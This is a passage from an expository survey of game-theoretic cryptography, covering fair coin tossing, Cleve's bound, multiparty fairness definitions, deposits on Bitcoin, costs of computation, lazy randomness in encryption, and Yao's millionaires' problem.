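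The 2013 payoffs are based on privacy and correctness, so they measure unfairness only indirectly. *How Fair is Your Protocol?* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2015) gives the attacker preferences about fairness itself. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attacker learns the result and whether the honest party does. Suppose the attacker gets 1 for being the only one to learn the result and 0 otherwise, ignoring the cost of taking over a party. If the parties learn the result in a fixed order, the attacker gets 1 by taking over whoever learns first. Tossing a coin for the order reduces the attacker's average payoff to 1/2. The second protocol is fairer, but most earlier definitions would reject both without distinguishing them.

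The 2015 paper finds optimal protocols by this measure for two parties and for larger groups. It also proves that, for a special class of payoffs, the new notion is strictly stronger than 1/p-security. The comparison exposed a weakness in the definition of 1/p-security, which the paper repairs.

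## Coin tossing by commitment, when a party may refuse to open

Two co-authors in different cities want to toss a coin to decide who will present their paper. Manuel Blum's protocol from 1981 lets them do this by exchanging messages:

1. The sender picks a random bit and sends a commitment to it.
2. The receiver picks a random bit and sends it openly.
3. The sender opens the commitment. If the bits differ, he gives the talk. If they are equal, she does.

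Hiding prevents the receiver from matching her bit to the sender's, and binding prevents him from changing his bit once he has seen hers. But he knows the result as soon as her bit arrives, and can refuse to open if he has lost. The bit commitment game treats such a refusal as harmless, although it is the main way to cheat in a coin toss.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose the talk is worth 1 to each of them. The value of a refusal depends on what happens next. If a refusal leads to a fresh toss that nobody can refuse, a sender who refuses whenever he has lost wins with probability

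1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

If a party can refuse up to three times to open his commitment, he loses only if four tosses in a row go against him, so he wins 15 times out of 16.

If a refusal counts as a loss, the committer gets 0 whether he opens a lost toss or refuses to open it, and he can't win more than half the time against a receiver who picks her bit at random. The receiver also loses if she quits, and the commitment's hiding property limits her chance of guessing his bit to 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Honest play is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium in which each party has an expected payoff of 1/2.

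This rule works only if the sender can't blame a missing opening on the network. The parties can rule out that excuse by posting their messages on a blockchain, where anyone can see whether the opening arrived before the deadline.

### Cleve's bound

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol can guarantee an unbiased coin. *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing* states the result this way: in any protocol with r rounds, an efficient attacker can bias the honest party's output by at least some constant divided by r. The attacker can do this just by quitting early.

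The proof resembles the argument about gradual release. Each party needs a backup bit to output if the other quits. Before the first message, the two backup bits are independent, so if both are fair they agree half the time. At the end they always agree. The protocol has r rounds of two messages each, so at least one of the 2r messages must raise the probability of agreement by 1/(4r) or more. The party about to send that message already knows its own backup bit. It can bias the other party's output by using that bit to decide whether to quit just before or just after sending. Comparing this attack with one that always quits just after sending shows that at least one of them causes a bias of 1/(16r) or more.

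More rounds reduce the bias. According to *Fair Coin Flipping*, the best known protocol for more than two decades dated from 1985. With r rounds, its bias for two parties was of order 1/√r. Moran, Naor and Segev (2015) reduced this to order 1/r, which matches Cleve's bound. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds give a bias of 1/100 with the 1985 protocol and 1/10,000 with the later one.

The loss rule doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the attacker can choose the direction of the bias. Under this rule, a party whose partner quits declares itself the winner. An attacker who quits at once therefore raises the other party's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, which is the largest possible bias but makes the attacker lose.

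The rule depends on knowing what each party wants. If the sender has a side bet that pays him 3 when the receiver gives the talk, he will refuse to open every time. A coin with no bias in either direction would protect against him too, but Cleve's bound rules it out.

### From two parties to many

Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, extended Blum's condition to larger groups, whose members may collude. In their example, each of n players publicly stakes 1 on the outcome 0 or the outcome 1, and the players then toss a coin together. Winners gain 1 and losers lose 1. There are several ways to say that a coalition of up to n − 1 players has no profitable attack:

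- Maximin fairness: the coalition can't lower any honest player's expected payoff.
- Cooperative-strategy-proof (CSP) fairness: the coalition can't raise its own total expected payoff.
- Strong Nash fairness: the coalition can't raise the expected payoff of every one of its members.

For two players with opposite bets, these definitions are all equivalent to Blum's condition. For three or more players, Chung and colleagues found that whether a fair protocol is possible depends on the definition and on how many players bet on each outcome.

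| Bets | Maximin | CSP | Strong Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player against all the others | Only if players can do no worse than quit | Possible | Possible |
| At least two players on each side | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Strong Nash fairness is the easiest to achieve. Two players with opposite bets run Blum's protocol, and everyone uses the result. A coalition in which every member gains must consist of players who made the same bet, so it contains at most one of the two, and that player can't bias the coin in their own favour. However, this definition doesn't account for colluders who share their winnings. If both players who run the protocol collude with a third who bet on 0, the three can fix the result at 0 and gain 1 in total, which is enough to compensate the one who bet on 1.

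CSP fairness covers such deals. When only one player bets on 0, everyone first commits to a bit. The lone player opens first, then the others open, and the sum of the bits decides the result. If any of the others refuses to open, the result is 0 and the player who refused loses the bet. The lone player could still bribe one of the others to refuse whenever the sum comes out as 1. The briber would gain exactly what the bribed player lost, so the pair would make no profit. The remaining players would lose money, though, so the protocol is not maximin-fair.

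Maximin fairness fails when each number has at least two backers. One can then split the players into two groups that each contain backers of both numbers. If each group acts as a single party, Cleve's theorem implies that one of them can bias the coin. A bias in either direction hurts someone in the other group.

Smaller coalitions are easier to resist. Wu, Asharov and Shi (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, determined when CSP fairness is possible for coalitions of a given size. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, give a formula for their own protocol, which tolerates coalitions of the same size. For 100 players, it gives these values:

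| Players who bet on the less popular number | Largest coalition tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 |

A protocol can guarantee an unbiased coin only against coalitions of fewer than half the players, here at most 49. The game-theoretic definition can be met against coalitions just one player larger when the bets are evenly divided, and against much larger ones when the bets are lopsided.

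These results require players to declare their true preferences. Branco and colleagues describe a coalition of three of the five players, whose members want 0, 0 and 1 but declare 0, 1 and 1. By Cleve's argument, the coalition can bias the coin in some direction. A protocol that is fair for the declared bets rules out only a bias towards 1, so the coalition must be able to bias the coin towards 0, which most of its members want. To prevent this, Branco and colleagues propose an authority that certifies each player's preference in advance and publishes only the totals. A player can still lie to the authority, but only before seeing how the others bet.

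Other papers drop the assumption of a two-sided coin with simple bets. Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) found that combining fair two-sided tosses does not always give a fair many-sided one. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, showed that protection against majority coalitions remains possible however players value the outcomes.

The protocols still depend on limits on computing power. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026), in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help*, proved that, without such limits, no game-theoretically fair toss can withstand coalitions of half the players or more, except when there are four players and three want the same result.

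### Threats that nobody would carry out

Under the loss rule, a party that refuses to open automatically loses. In other settings, the other party has to choose how to respond to a refusal, and a Nash equilibrium may then depend on a threat that this party would not carry out.

Suppose the toss decides which of the two drivers from Katz's example crosses the narrow bridge first. The winner drives and gets 3, and the loser waits and gets 1. Either driver can also park across the bridge, which gives the one who parks −2 and the other −1. If the receiver plans to park after a refusal, a sender who has lost the toss would get −1 instead of 1 by refusing, so he opens the commitment. But once he has refused, parking is her worst choice. If he expects her to give way instead, he can refuse, drive and get 3.

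Subgame perfection would rule out her plan, but it would also rule out Blum's protocol. For any particular commitment, either the trivial program "always answer 0" or the trivial program "always answer 1" is certain to win for the receiver, so the random answer the protocol prescribes is never her best reply.

In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) observed that these two failures to play optimally affect the other party differently. The sender benefits because the receiver can't pick the winning answer, so her mistake doesn't threaten him. Parking across the bridge is a threat, because it deters the other party from a move he would otherwise make. They therefore weakened subgame perfection so that it rules out only threats.

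Their definition works backwards from the last round and uses a small tolerance ε. A player faces a threat in a round if some other move there would raise its expected payoff by more than ε when play continues with no threats in later rounds. If several threat-free continuations are possible, the other move must be better in all of them. A pair of strategies is a threat-free Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone and neither faces a threat in any round.

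They also had to deal with programs that contain ready-made answers, so for each key length they admit only programs that break the cryptography with an advantage of at most ε. A program with the answers for 128-bit keys built in is excluded at 128 bits but may be admitted at 256, where those answers are useless. For any ε that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial, every efficient program is admitted once the keys are long enough.

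The definition also removes the empty threat from the game with the all-zero string. In every computational threat-free equilibrium, player 2 answers zeros with zeros, except perhaps with negligible probability.

Gradwohl and colleagues also proved that Blum's toss with the loss rule is a computational threat-free equilibrium. The proof checks the rounds from last to first:

- In round 3, the sender opens whenever he has won. If he has lost, binding leaves him nothing better to do.
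- In round 2, the receiver can't guess his bit with an advantage above ε. She could gain more only if he sometimes failed to open a winning commitment, and he has no reason to do that.
- In round 1, the sender can't gain by choosing his bit differently, because her answer is random. If his choice did give her a reason to change her answer, the change would help her and so hurt him.

In the drivers' game, the remedy is to follow a refusal with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the party who refused. If the sender refuses, the receiver drives and the sender waits. The sender gets 1, the same as if he had opened a lost toss, and the receiver is willing to carry out the plan because she gets 3. An earlier protocol by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin instead punished a quitting party with whatever action hurt that party most, even if it also hurt the punisher.

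The remedy works if the toss chooses among Nash equilibria and no other mixture of them would be better for both players. The definition covers only two players and allows simultaneous moves only at the end. Gradwohl and colleagues left larger groups, where players might collude, for future work.

### Deposits for opening on time

A deposit makes the penalty automatic in another way. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, constructed timed commitments, in which the sender must reveal his secret by a deadline or pay a fine. A simple version works like this:

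1. The sender locks some coins in a Bitcoin transaction that contains a hash of his bit and a random string. He can take the coins back only by publishing both.
2. He also gives the receiver a signed transaction that pays the coins to her but becomes valid only after the deadline.
3. If he opens in time, he recovers his money. If he doesn't, she takes it.

The deposit has to cover what a sender who has lost could gain by refusing. Let v be the value of winning, q the chance that he still wins after a refusal, and d the deposit. Opening brings him 0 and refusing brings q·v − d, so he opens if

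d ≥ q·v.

If a refusal leads to a fresh toss and winning is worth 100, the deposit must be at least 50, because a party who has lost the toss can expect 50 from a fresh one. Without a deposit, refusing raises his average payoff by 25, from 50 to 75. A deposit of 25 would be too small, because he forfeits it only when he refuses, which happens half the time. With a deposit of 40, he gains 10 by refusing a lost toss, so he expects 55 overall instead of 50.

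Allowing repeated refusals doesn't change the minimum deposit if each new toss requires a new deposit. Let V be the value of a toss to a sender who refuses to open whenever he loses. Then V = v/2 + (V − d)/2, so V = v − d. With v = 100 and a deposit of 40, V is 60. Refusing benefits the sender only if V is larger than d, which again means that d is below v/2. The minimum does rise if the receiver can't always collect the deposit. If he collects it only 80% of the time, the minimum is 62.5 instead of 50.

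Bentov and Kumaresan, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, apply the same idea to general computations, where a party that quits after receiving its result pays an agreed penalty. For example, the two drilling firms could use deposits instead of hiding the decisive round. With Groce and Katz's payoffs, the second firm gets 0.5 by completing the simple swap. If it quits after reading the first firm's finding, the first firm has to guess, and the second firm's expected payoff rises to 0.75. A deposit of 0.25 removes that gain. With the payoffs of the original fairness game, where Groce and Katz's construction fails, a party gains 0.5 by quitting, so a deposit of 0.5 is enough.

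Bartoletti and Zunino (2017), in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*, note that earlier Bitcoin lotteries needed deposits that grew with the square of the number of players, and propose one with a constant deposit. Deposits can grow this way if a player who refuses to open must pay every other player the whole pot, which comes to 9 × 10 = 90 for ten players who each stake 1. This compensates the victims in full, but a much smaller deposit can deter a rational player acting alone. If a refusal leads to a new lottery for the same pot, a player who has lost gains a one-in-ten chance of winning 10, an expected gain of 1, so a deposit of 1 is enough.

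### Checking incentives by machine

In a real protocol, quitting is one of many options, and listing them by hand is slow and error-prone. *Game Modeling of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) describes a partly automated way to turn a protocol into a game tree. A program called CheckMate then examines every path through the tree to check whether an honest participant can lose money and whether a group can profit by colluding. At every point in the tree, a player must have the option of doing nothing, so a refusal to open can't be overlooked.

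CheckMate accepts payoffs that contain symbols instead of fixed numbers. For a sender who has lost a coin toss, one could enter 0 for opening and q·v − d for refusing, with the condition d ≥ q·v, and check all permitted values at once. CheckMate also allows infinitely small payoffs, which matter only when the ordinary ones are equal. These can represent a slight preference for finishing a protocol that otherwise brings no gain.

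Rain and colleagues' main example is Lightning, a system for making many Bitcoin payments while recording only a few transactions on the blockchain. Two users lock money in a channel and keep updating how they divide it. Either can close the channel by publishing the latest division. If one publishes an outdated division instead, the other can prove it and prevent the cheater from receiving anything, so the cheater's balance acts as a deposit.

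Suppose a user is currently entitled to 4 coins but an old division gave her 7. If the other user fails to react in time with probability p, she gets 7p coins on average by publishing the old division, so cheating is profitable on average if p is above 4/7. If her current balance is 0, she has nothing to lose, and cheating is profitable on average for any positive p.

Lightning can also route a payment through intermediaries. The recipient picks a secret, and each person along the route promises to pay the next one for revealing it. To send m through three intermediaries who each charge a fee f, the payer promises m + 3f to the first, who promises m + 2f to the second, who promises m + f to the third, who promises m to the recipient. The recipient reveals the secret to collect m, and each intermediary in turn then uses it to collect from the previous person on the route.

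But the third intermediary can pass the secret directly to the first, bypassing the second. The first collects m + 3f from the payer, the third has paid m to the recipient, and together they keep 3f instead of 2f. The second neither pays nor receives money, so it loses only its expected fee. Rain and colleagues include sharing secrets as a possible move, so the tree contains this deviation.

CheckMate has been used to model very large games, including a phase of Lightning and FAsset, a proprietary protocol for exchanging digital currencies on the Flare blockchain. The game trees can have millions of paths. They have no random moves, however, so CheckMate can examine the sender's choice after a lost toss but not the toss itself. PRISM-games, an extension of the protocol checker PRISM, can handle random moves but needs a specific number for every payoff.

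## When computing and sending messages cost something

Running a protocol takes computing time, electricity and network traffic. Higo and colleagues proved their equivalences for oblivious transfer (OT) and bit commitment on the assumption that using these resources doesn't lower a party's utility. The equivalences fail when it does.

Let H be a party's payoff from honest play before costs, Q its payoff from quitting at once, and κ the cost of running the protocol. Honest play can be an equilibrium only if

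κ ≤ H − Q,

apart from a negligible difference. In the OT and commitment games, a run that never starts is worth as much as a perfect protocol. H − Q is therefore zero, and a party does better by quitting even if the run costs only 0.001. Longer keys don't help, because they make the computation more expensive.

The 2016 paper *Game-Theoretic Security of Commitment Protocols under a Realistic Cost Model* concludes that conventional commitment protocols are not game-theoretically secure once communication and computation have a non-negligible cost. To be secure in this sense, a protocol needs abort detection, meaning a party can tell when the other has quit.

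The inequality suggests why. Suppose a party that quits loses c if the other notices, which happens with probability d. The condition becomes κ ≤ H − Q + d·c, or d·c ≥ κ when H and Q are equal. In that case, with a cost κ of 0.01 and a penalty c of 0.1, the other party has to notice at least one time in ten. If the other party never notices, d is zero and the penalty has no effect, however large it is. Detection has no effect either unless c is positive. A forfeited deposit would provide such a penalty, but the 2013 commitment game attaches none to quitting.

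A party can also save effort by skipping a step that nobody sees. In Pedersen's commitment scheme, the sender checks the receiver's number h. An honest receiver's h always passes, so a sender facing one can skip the check and lose nothing. If the effort of checking lowers his utility by a non-negligible amount, honest play is not an equilibrium, however heavy the penalty for quitting. But if he skips the check, a dishonest receiver can learn his bit. The same problem affects any check that takes effort and that an honest partner always passes.

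### A sender who doesn't care about the secret

*Public-Key Encryption with Lazy Parties* (Yasunaga, 2016) studies a hidden shortcut of this kind. For example, a teacher promises to send students their grades in encrypted form. Secure encryption mixes a fresh random string into each message, and good randomness can be hard to generate, especially for low-power devices. The teacher doesn't mind if other people learn the grades, so he uses a string of zeros instead. Anyone can then encrypt each possible grade with the student's public key and the same zeros, and see which result matches the teacher's message.

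In Yasunaga's game, an attacker picks two lists of messages, a coin toss decides which list the sender encrypts, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The sender and the receiver each choose between good and bad randomness twice, once for generating keys and once for encryption. Bad randomness is free, but the attacker knows it. Each party's utility is

u = −α·Win − β·Num

if the encrypted list contains a message that matters to that party, and −β·Num otherwise. Win is 1 if the attacker guesses right and 0 if not, and Num counts how often the party paid for good randomness. A blind guess is right half the time, so perfect secrecy is worth α/2. Yasunaga assumes that this exceeds the total price of good randomness, which is 2β if a party needs it both times. In the examples below, α is 10 and β is 1.

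Ordinary public-key encryption fails in this game because the sender has no secret key. Giving him one stops the attacker from repeating the encryption, but if he uses zeros every time, two equal grades for the same student still produce identical ciphertexts. Yasunaga concludes that a secure scheme needs a secret key for the sender and at least two rounds of communication.

Two rounds are enough if the receiver doesn't know in advance whether the message matters to her. She picks a random string and sends it encrypted with the sender's public key, and he returns the bitwise sum of that string and the message. She makes the effort to generate a good random string because the message might matter to her. But if she knows that it matters only to the sender, she uses a bad one, and the attacker can read the message.

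To cover this case, Yasunaga adds a third round:

1. The receiver picks a string r₁ and sends it encrypted with the sender's public key.
2. The sender picks a string r₂ and sends it encrypted with the receiver's public key. Both parties compute the bitwise sum of r₁ and r₂, which is random if at least one of the strings is. The sender encrypts the message for the receiver, using the first half of the sum as his randomness, and sends that too.
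3. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again with the sender's public key, using the second half of the sum, and publishes the result.

Both parties are supposed to use good randomness to generate their keys. For encryption, each party makes the effort to use good randomness only if the message matters to them, except that the receiver also does so if she doesn't know whether it matters to her.

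Although the sender already knows the message, the last step gives him a reason to generate a good key, because a weak key would expose his own messages as well as the receiver's. Without this step, a weak key would expose only messages that matter to the receiver, and the sender could protect the messages he cares about with a good r₂ alone.

Suppose a message matters only to the sender, and the receiver knows this and uses bad randomness for encryption. His options are:

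| Sender uses good randomness for | Attacker guesses right | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and encryption | Half the time | −7 |
| Keys only | Always | −11 |
| Encryption only | Always | −11 |
| Neither | Always | −10 |

Honesty yields 3 more than the best alternative, a margin equal to α/2 − 2β. The receiver's payoffs are the same when a message matters only to her. Yasunaga therefore describes the honest strategies as a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any real deviation lowers a party's utility by a non-negligible amount. This equilibrium is much more stable than those in the OT and commitment games, where a party is indifferent between honesty and quitting.

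The margin comes partly from leaving out other ways to save effort. The parties can choose only the quality of their randomness, so the sender can't refuse to send the message and the receiver can't skip the third step. That step requires her to compute an encryption and doesn't benefit her once the sender has made his key.

Another difficulty is that Yasunaga judges a strategy by its worst case over all attackers and all choices of which messages matter. The sender's worst case is always a message he cares about, so using good randomness on unimportant messages doesn't lower his score. Taken literally, the definition gives him no reason to be lazy. Ordinary encryption with a sender who always uses good randomness would then be a Nash equilibrium, contrary to the impossibility result, and the three-round equilibrium would not be strict. Both results seem to hold if each party considers the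 worst case only over what it doesn't know, because a sender who can see that a message is unimportant then counts the full effort of protecting it.

If both parties know that a message matters to both, one good string is enough, and each would rather the other generated it. The one who does gets −7 and the other −6, but if neither does, both get −11. As in the narrow bridge example, there are two equilibria, and the outcome is bad if each party holds out for the one it prefers. Yasunaga proposes a simple way to avoid that outcome.

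A single message can be enough if the parties also want to protect their secret keys. In some schemes that combine encryption with a signature, anyone who knows the random string behind a ciphertext can compute the sender's secret key. This is normally a defect, but here it gives the sender a reason to spend the computation needed for good randomness, even if he doesn't care about the message, because using all zeros as the random string would reveal his key.

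### Punishing laziness over many messages

People usually generate a key once and use it for many messages. Yasunaga and Yuzawa (2018) used this fact in *Repeated Games for Generating Randomness in Encryption* to remove the third round. The sender and receiver again exchange r₁ and r₂ in encrypted form, but they now join the strings end to end instead of adding them. The sender then adds the joined string to the message bit by bit. If either party uses zeros, the attacker can read half of the message, so each party relies on the other to generate a random string.

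For a single message, a sender who doesn't care about it would still use zeros. Over many messages, the parties can follow a grim trigger strategy, in which both use good randomness for every message, important or not, until one of them uses zeros. From then on, both use zeros.

Let c be the price of good randomness for one message, u the loss when the attacker can read a message that matters to the party, and p the share of messages that do. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 expresses patience: a payoff one message later counts δ times as much. A party that becomes lazy at an unimportant message saves c now and on every later message, which is worth c/(1 − δ). In return, it loses p·u on average for each message after the current one, which adds up to δ·p·u/(1 − δ). Laziness therefore doesn't pay if

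p > c/(δ·u).

The theorem also requires p > (2 − δ)·c/u, which deters a party from generating a weak key at the start. This adds nothing, because δ·(2 − δ) is always less than 1, and Yasunaga gave only the simpler condition in the 2017 talk. For u = 10, each party has to care about more than the following share of messages:

| Discount factor | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
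| 0.2 | 50% | Impossible |

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, an honest party expects a total utility of −11, including −1 for its key. If it cares about 20% of messages, being lazy from the first message on gives it at most −19. If it cares about only 10%, laziness can give it −10, which is better than −11, so the threat is too weak to deter it.

The shorter scheme uses more randomness because both parties must use it for every message, while in the three-round scheme a party can use less for messages it knows to be unimportant. The shorter scheme also requires each party to detect whether the other avoided generating a random string. A string of zeros is easy to detect, since each party decrypts the other's string. But a party could stretch a short, guessable number into a string that looks random, and the other would have no obvious way to notice.

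Yasunaga and Yuzawa proved that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium and left subgame perfection for future work. The punishment doesn't seem to be an empty threat. Once one party uses zeros, the attacker can read half of every message anyway, so the other party has no reason to keep using good randomness. The strategy is flawed after a party has generated a weak key, because that party must keep using good randomness for encryption even though the key already exposes half of every message. Treating a weak key as a trigger for the punishment would probably fix this.

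### Charging players for the program they run

Halpern and Pass include costs in a more general way. Each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the outcome and on the complexity of the programs. Complexity can stand for running time, memory use or code length.

In one example, a player is asked whether a large odd number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Ordinary game theory treats computation as free, so the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation costs money, working out the answer is worthwhile only when it costs less than $1.

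Costs can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a program that makes a fixed move costs 1, and a program that randomizes costs 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing and costs less, so neither player randomizes. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one can do better by switching. Halpern and Pass show that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if randomizing is free and the payoffs and type probabilities are computable.

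Blum's coin toss has the same problem. If the receiver picks her bit at random, a sender who always commits to 0 still wins half the time and avoids the work of generating a random bit.

If anyone can download the prescribed program but a cheat has to write a different one, a tiny gain from cheating doesn't justify the effort. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why players might ignore small gains. The programming effort does little to deter a party from quitting, because quitting takes hardly any programming.

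Their definition of security starts from a mediator, which does the job of the trusted centre in non-cooperative computation. A protocol implements the mediator if it can replace the mediator without spoiling the players' incentives. If a game in a broad class has an equilibrium in which players give the mediator their true inputs and output its answers, then running the protocol on the same inputs must also be an equilibrium, up to a small error. The results must have the same probabilities in both cases. The equilibrium with the mediator must also be robust, meaning that it survives if the players get faster computers. In the strong version of the definition, a player who would rather do nothing than use the mediator must also prefer doing nothing to running the protocol.

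By the equivalence theorem, a protocol implements the mediator in this strong sense if and only if it is a "weak precise" secure computation of the mediator's function. The theorem holds for games in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and nobody prefers to compute more, under some assumptions about how to measure complexity.

"Precise" refers to the simulator's running time. In the usual definition of secure computation, the simulator's worst-case running time may be polynomially larger than the attacker's. Precise security compares the two times in each run. If the simulator produces a view in which the attacker took t steps, the simulator may take at most p(n, t) steps, for example 2t.

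Suppose an attack takes 10 steps in 99 runs out of 100 and 10,000 steps in the remaining one, or about 110 on average. The usual definition allows a simulator that always takes 10,000 steps. If each step costs 0.0001, the attack costs 0.011 on average and the simulation costs 1. If the attack brings in 0.5, it is profitable in the protocol, but imitating it with the mediator is not. Honesty could therefore be an equilibrium with the mediator but not in the protocol. A simulator that takes at most twice as long as the attacker in every run costs at most 0.022 on average, so imitating the attack with the mediator would be profitable too.

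"Weak" means that the simulator may be different for each test used to tell its output from a real run, and for each distribution of inputs. Ordinary zero-knowledge guarantees deniability, meaning that a conversation leaves no evidence that it took place, but the weak version doesn't.

The proof first assumes that the protocol is secure. The simulator then converts any profitable deviation from the protocol into a deviation with the mediator that has nearly the same outcome and a similar cost. Such a deviation can't be profitable, because honesty is an equilibrium with the mediator. For the converse, Halpern and Pass suppose that no simulator can imitate some attack, so a test can always distinguish the attack from the simulation. They then build a game in which the test's result determines the payoff. In the main case, doing nothing is best with the mediator, but the attack gives a higher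 payoff in the protocol, so the protocol fails the strong version of the definition.

The utilities in the OT and commitment games include privacy, correctness and voyeurism, but Halpern and Pass don't write any of these into theirs. In their approach, privacy follows because the protocol has to work in every game of the class, including games in which one party profits from what the protocol reveals about the other.

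This argument depends on charging for computation. In the earlier proof that 16 is a power of 2 with a small exponent, the prover sends the exponent, 4. If computation is free, the verifier could have found the exponent herself, so she gains nothing of value from the proof. If computation has a cost, the exponent is worth what the search would have cost her, which is a lot for large numbers. Halpern and Pass note that without computing costs, a protocol can implement a mediator and still be insecure.

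Their theorem doesn't solve the problem in the inequality at the start, because it assumes that running the protocol honestly lowers a player's utility no more than using the mediator does. If the class included games in which every step lowered a player's utility, a player might be willing to use the mediator but not the protocol. They therefore suggest a coarse measure of complexity in which, for example, the first T steps are free or n² steps count as one unit. This is reasonable if players don't notice small amounts of computation, but it makes participation free again for any protocol that is short enough.

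The equivalence also means that, for this broad class of games, a designer gains little from assuming that players are rational. Halpern and Pass expect simpler protocols for narrower classes. For example, suppose that honest players always get 1/2, a player who cheats successfully gets at most 1, and another player can reduce a caught cheater's payoff to 0. A protocol that catches cheaters half the time is then good enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is at most 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

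Halpern and Pass also suggest using computation as a form of payment. In the merger example, a firm that doesn't want to merge might say yes to mislead the other. Suppose the protocol makes every firm that says yes solve a puzzle whose computing time lowers its utility by 2. A firm that gains 1 from misleading the other would then lose 1 overall by lying. A firm that wants to merge will still solve the puzzle if learning the result is worth more than 2 to it. Halpern and Pass left the details of such a protocol for future work.

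## The millionaires' problem: may the opponent's guess be assumed?

Two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without telling each other how much they own. Andrew Yao posed this problem in 1982, and it became the standard example of computing a function on private inputs. Yasunaga, who co-wrote the papers that turned oblivious transfer (OT) and bit commitment into games, used it in the 2017 talk to ask whether such equivalences between cryptographic security and equilibrium are natural as game theory. The doubt arises because a proof that a protocol is not an equilibrium may assume that the opponent's guess algorithm performs badly, and without that assumption the game seems to guarantee less.

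### The game and its equivalence theorem

Suppose Alice owns 6 or 8 million and Bob owns 2 or 4 million. Alice is richer in all four combinations, so the result doesn't help either of them tell which amount the other has. A protocol is cryptographically secure if it is correct and no efficient program lets a party guess, with probability more than negligibly above ½, which of an honest partner's two possible amounts is the true one. This must hold for every choice of two possible amounts for each party where all four combinations give the same result.

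In the game, two fair coins pick the amounts and the parties run the protocol. Each party's guess algorithm then names one of the other's two amounts. Four variables, each 1 or 0, record the outcome:

- *suc_A* is 1 if Alice outputs the right result or the run stops early, and *suc_B* is the same for Bob.
- *guess_A* is 1 if Alice's guess algorithm names Bob's true amount, and *guess_B* is 1 if his names hers.

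Both millionaires want the right result, want to know the other's fortune and want to hide their own:

u_A = suc_A + guess_A − guess_B

u_B = suc_B + guess_B − guess_A

In a perfect protocol, each expects 1 + ½ − ½ = 1.

Yasunaga proves that a protocol is cryptographically secure if and only if, for every pair of guess algorithms, neither party can raise its expected utility by changing the program it runs. The guess algorithms stay the same when a party changes its program. Yasunaga calls this condition a Nash equilibrium *modoki*, Japanese for "imitation".

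To prove that an insecure protocol is not such an equilibrium, one picks suitable guess algorithms and finds a deviation that pays:

- If the result is sometimes wrong, let both parties guess by tossing a coin. Alice gains by quitting at once, because a run that stops early counts as a success.
- If an honest Bob can learn something about Alice's fortune, give him the guess algorithm that does so, and let her toss a coin. She again gains by quitting at once.
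- If Bob can learn something only by running another program, let Alice toss a coin. He gains by running that program and then quitting, which keeps *suc_B* at 1.

The proof outline for the other direction has a gap. If Alice can raise her utility, then she gets the right result more often, guesses better or makes Bob guess worse. In the outline, a fall in Bob's success rate means that he could learn something from the protocol. But his success rate can also fall below one half, because he may have a foolish guess algorithm that Alice can make fail every time by quitting at the right moments, as in the fail-stop privacy game. Her utility then rises from 1 to 1.5 even in a perfectly secure protocol. Measuring how far a guess's success rate is from one half, as in the commitment game, would repair the theorem.

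### Who chooses the guess algorithm?

Yasunaga objects that the definition lets Alice assume Bob uses whichever guess algorithm makes her deviation beneficial, although that algorithm is part of Bob's strategy. The definition also lacks a default guess, which a complete strategy needs. Yasunaga suggests a coin toss.

The assumption matters most when an attack backfires. In the last case of the proof, Bob attacks and Alice tosses a coin, even if his attack has just shown her how much he owns. If she wanted to know his fortune, she would look at what the attack revealed instead of tossing a coin. The commitment game allows the same free choice. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Oblivious Transfer*, the coin toss is at least part of the honest strategy, but an honest party still ignores whatever the attack reveals.

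Let A and B be the prescribed programs, B* any other program for Bob, and D_A and D_B the guess algorithms. The two definitions differ as follows.

| | Original definition | Yasunaga's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's deviation breaks the equilibrium if | ∃ B*, D_B, D_A and amounts | ∃ B*, D_B and amounts, ∀ D_A |
| such that his utility from | (B*, D_B) | (B*, D_B) |
| against (A, D_A) is higher than from | (B, D_B) | (B, coin toss) |
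| The protocol is an equilibrium if, for all B*, D_B and amounts, he gains nothing | for every D_A | for at least one D_A |

In the original definition, Bob's attack and Alice's guess algorithm are chosen together, so an attack counts if it raises his utility against even one guess algorithm. In the alternative, Bob's attack is chosen first, and it counts only if it raises his utility whatever Alice then does with the information she has received. Yasunaga calls a protocol in which neither party has such a deviation an adaptive Nash equilibrium, again with the suffix *modoki*.

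Suppose the protocol is correct and honest parties learn nothing about each other's amounts. Let P_B be the probability that Bob's guess is right after his attack, P_A the highest probability that any efficient guess algorithm gives Alice, and S_B the probability that *suc_B* is 1. His attack then pays against every guess only if

P_B − P_A > 1 − S_B.

He has to learn more about Alice than she can learn about him, by enough to make up for any damage to his own result.

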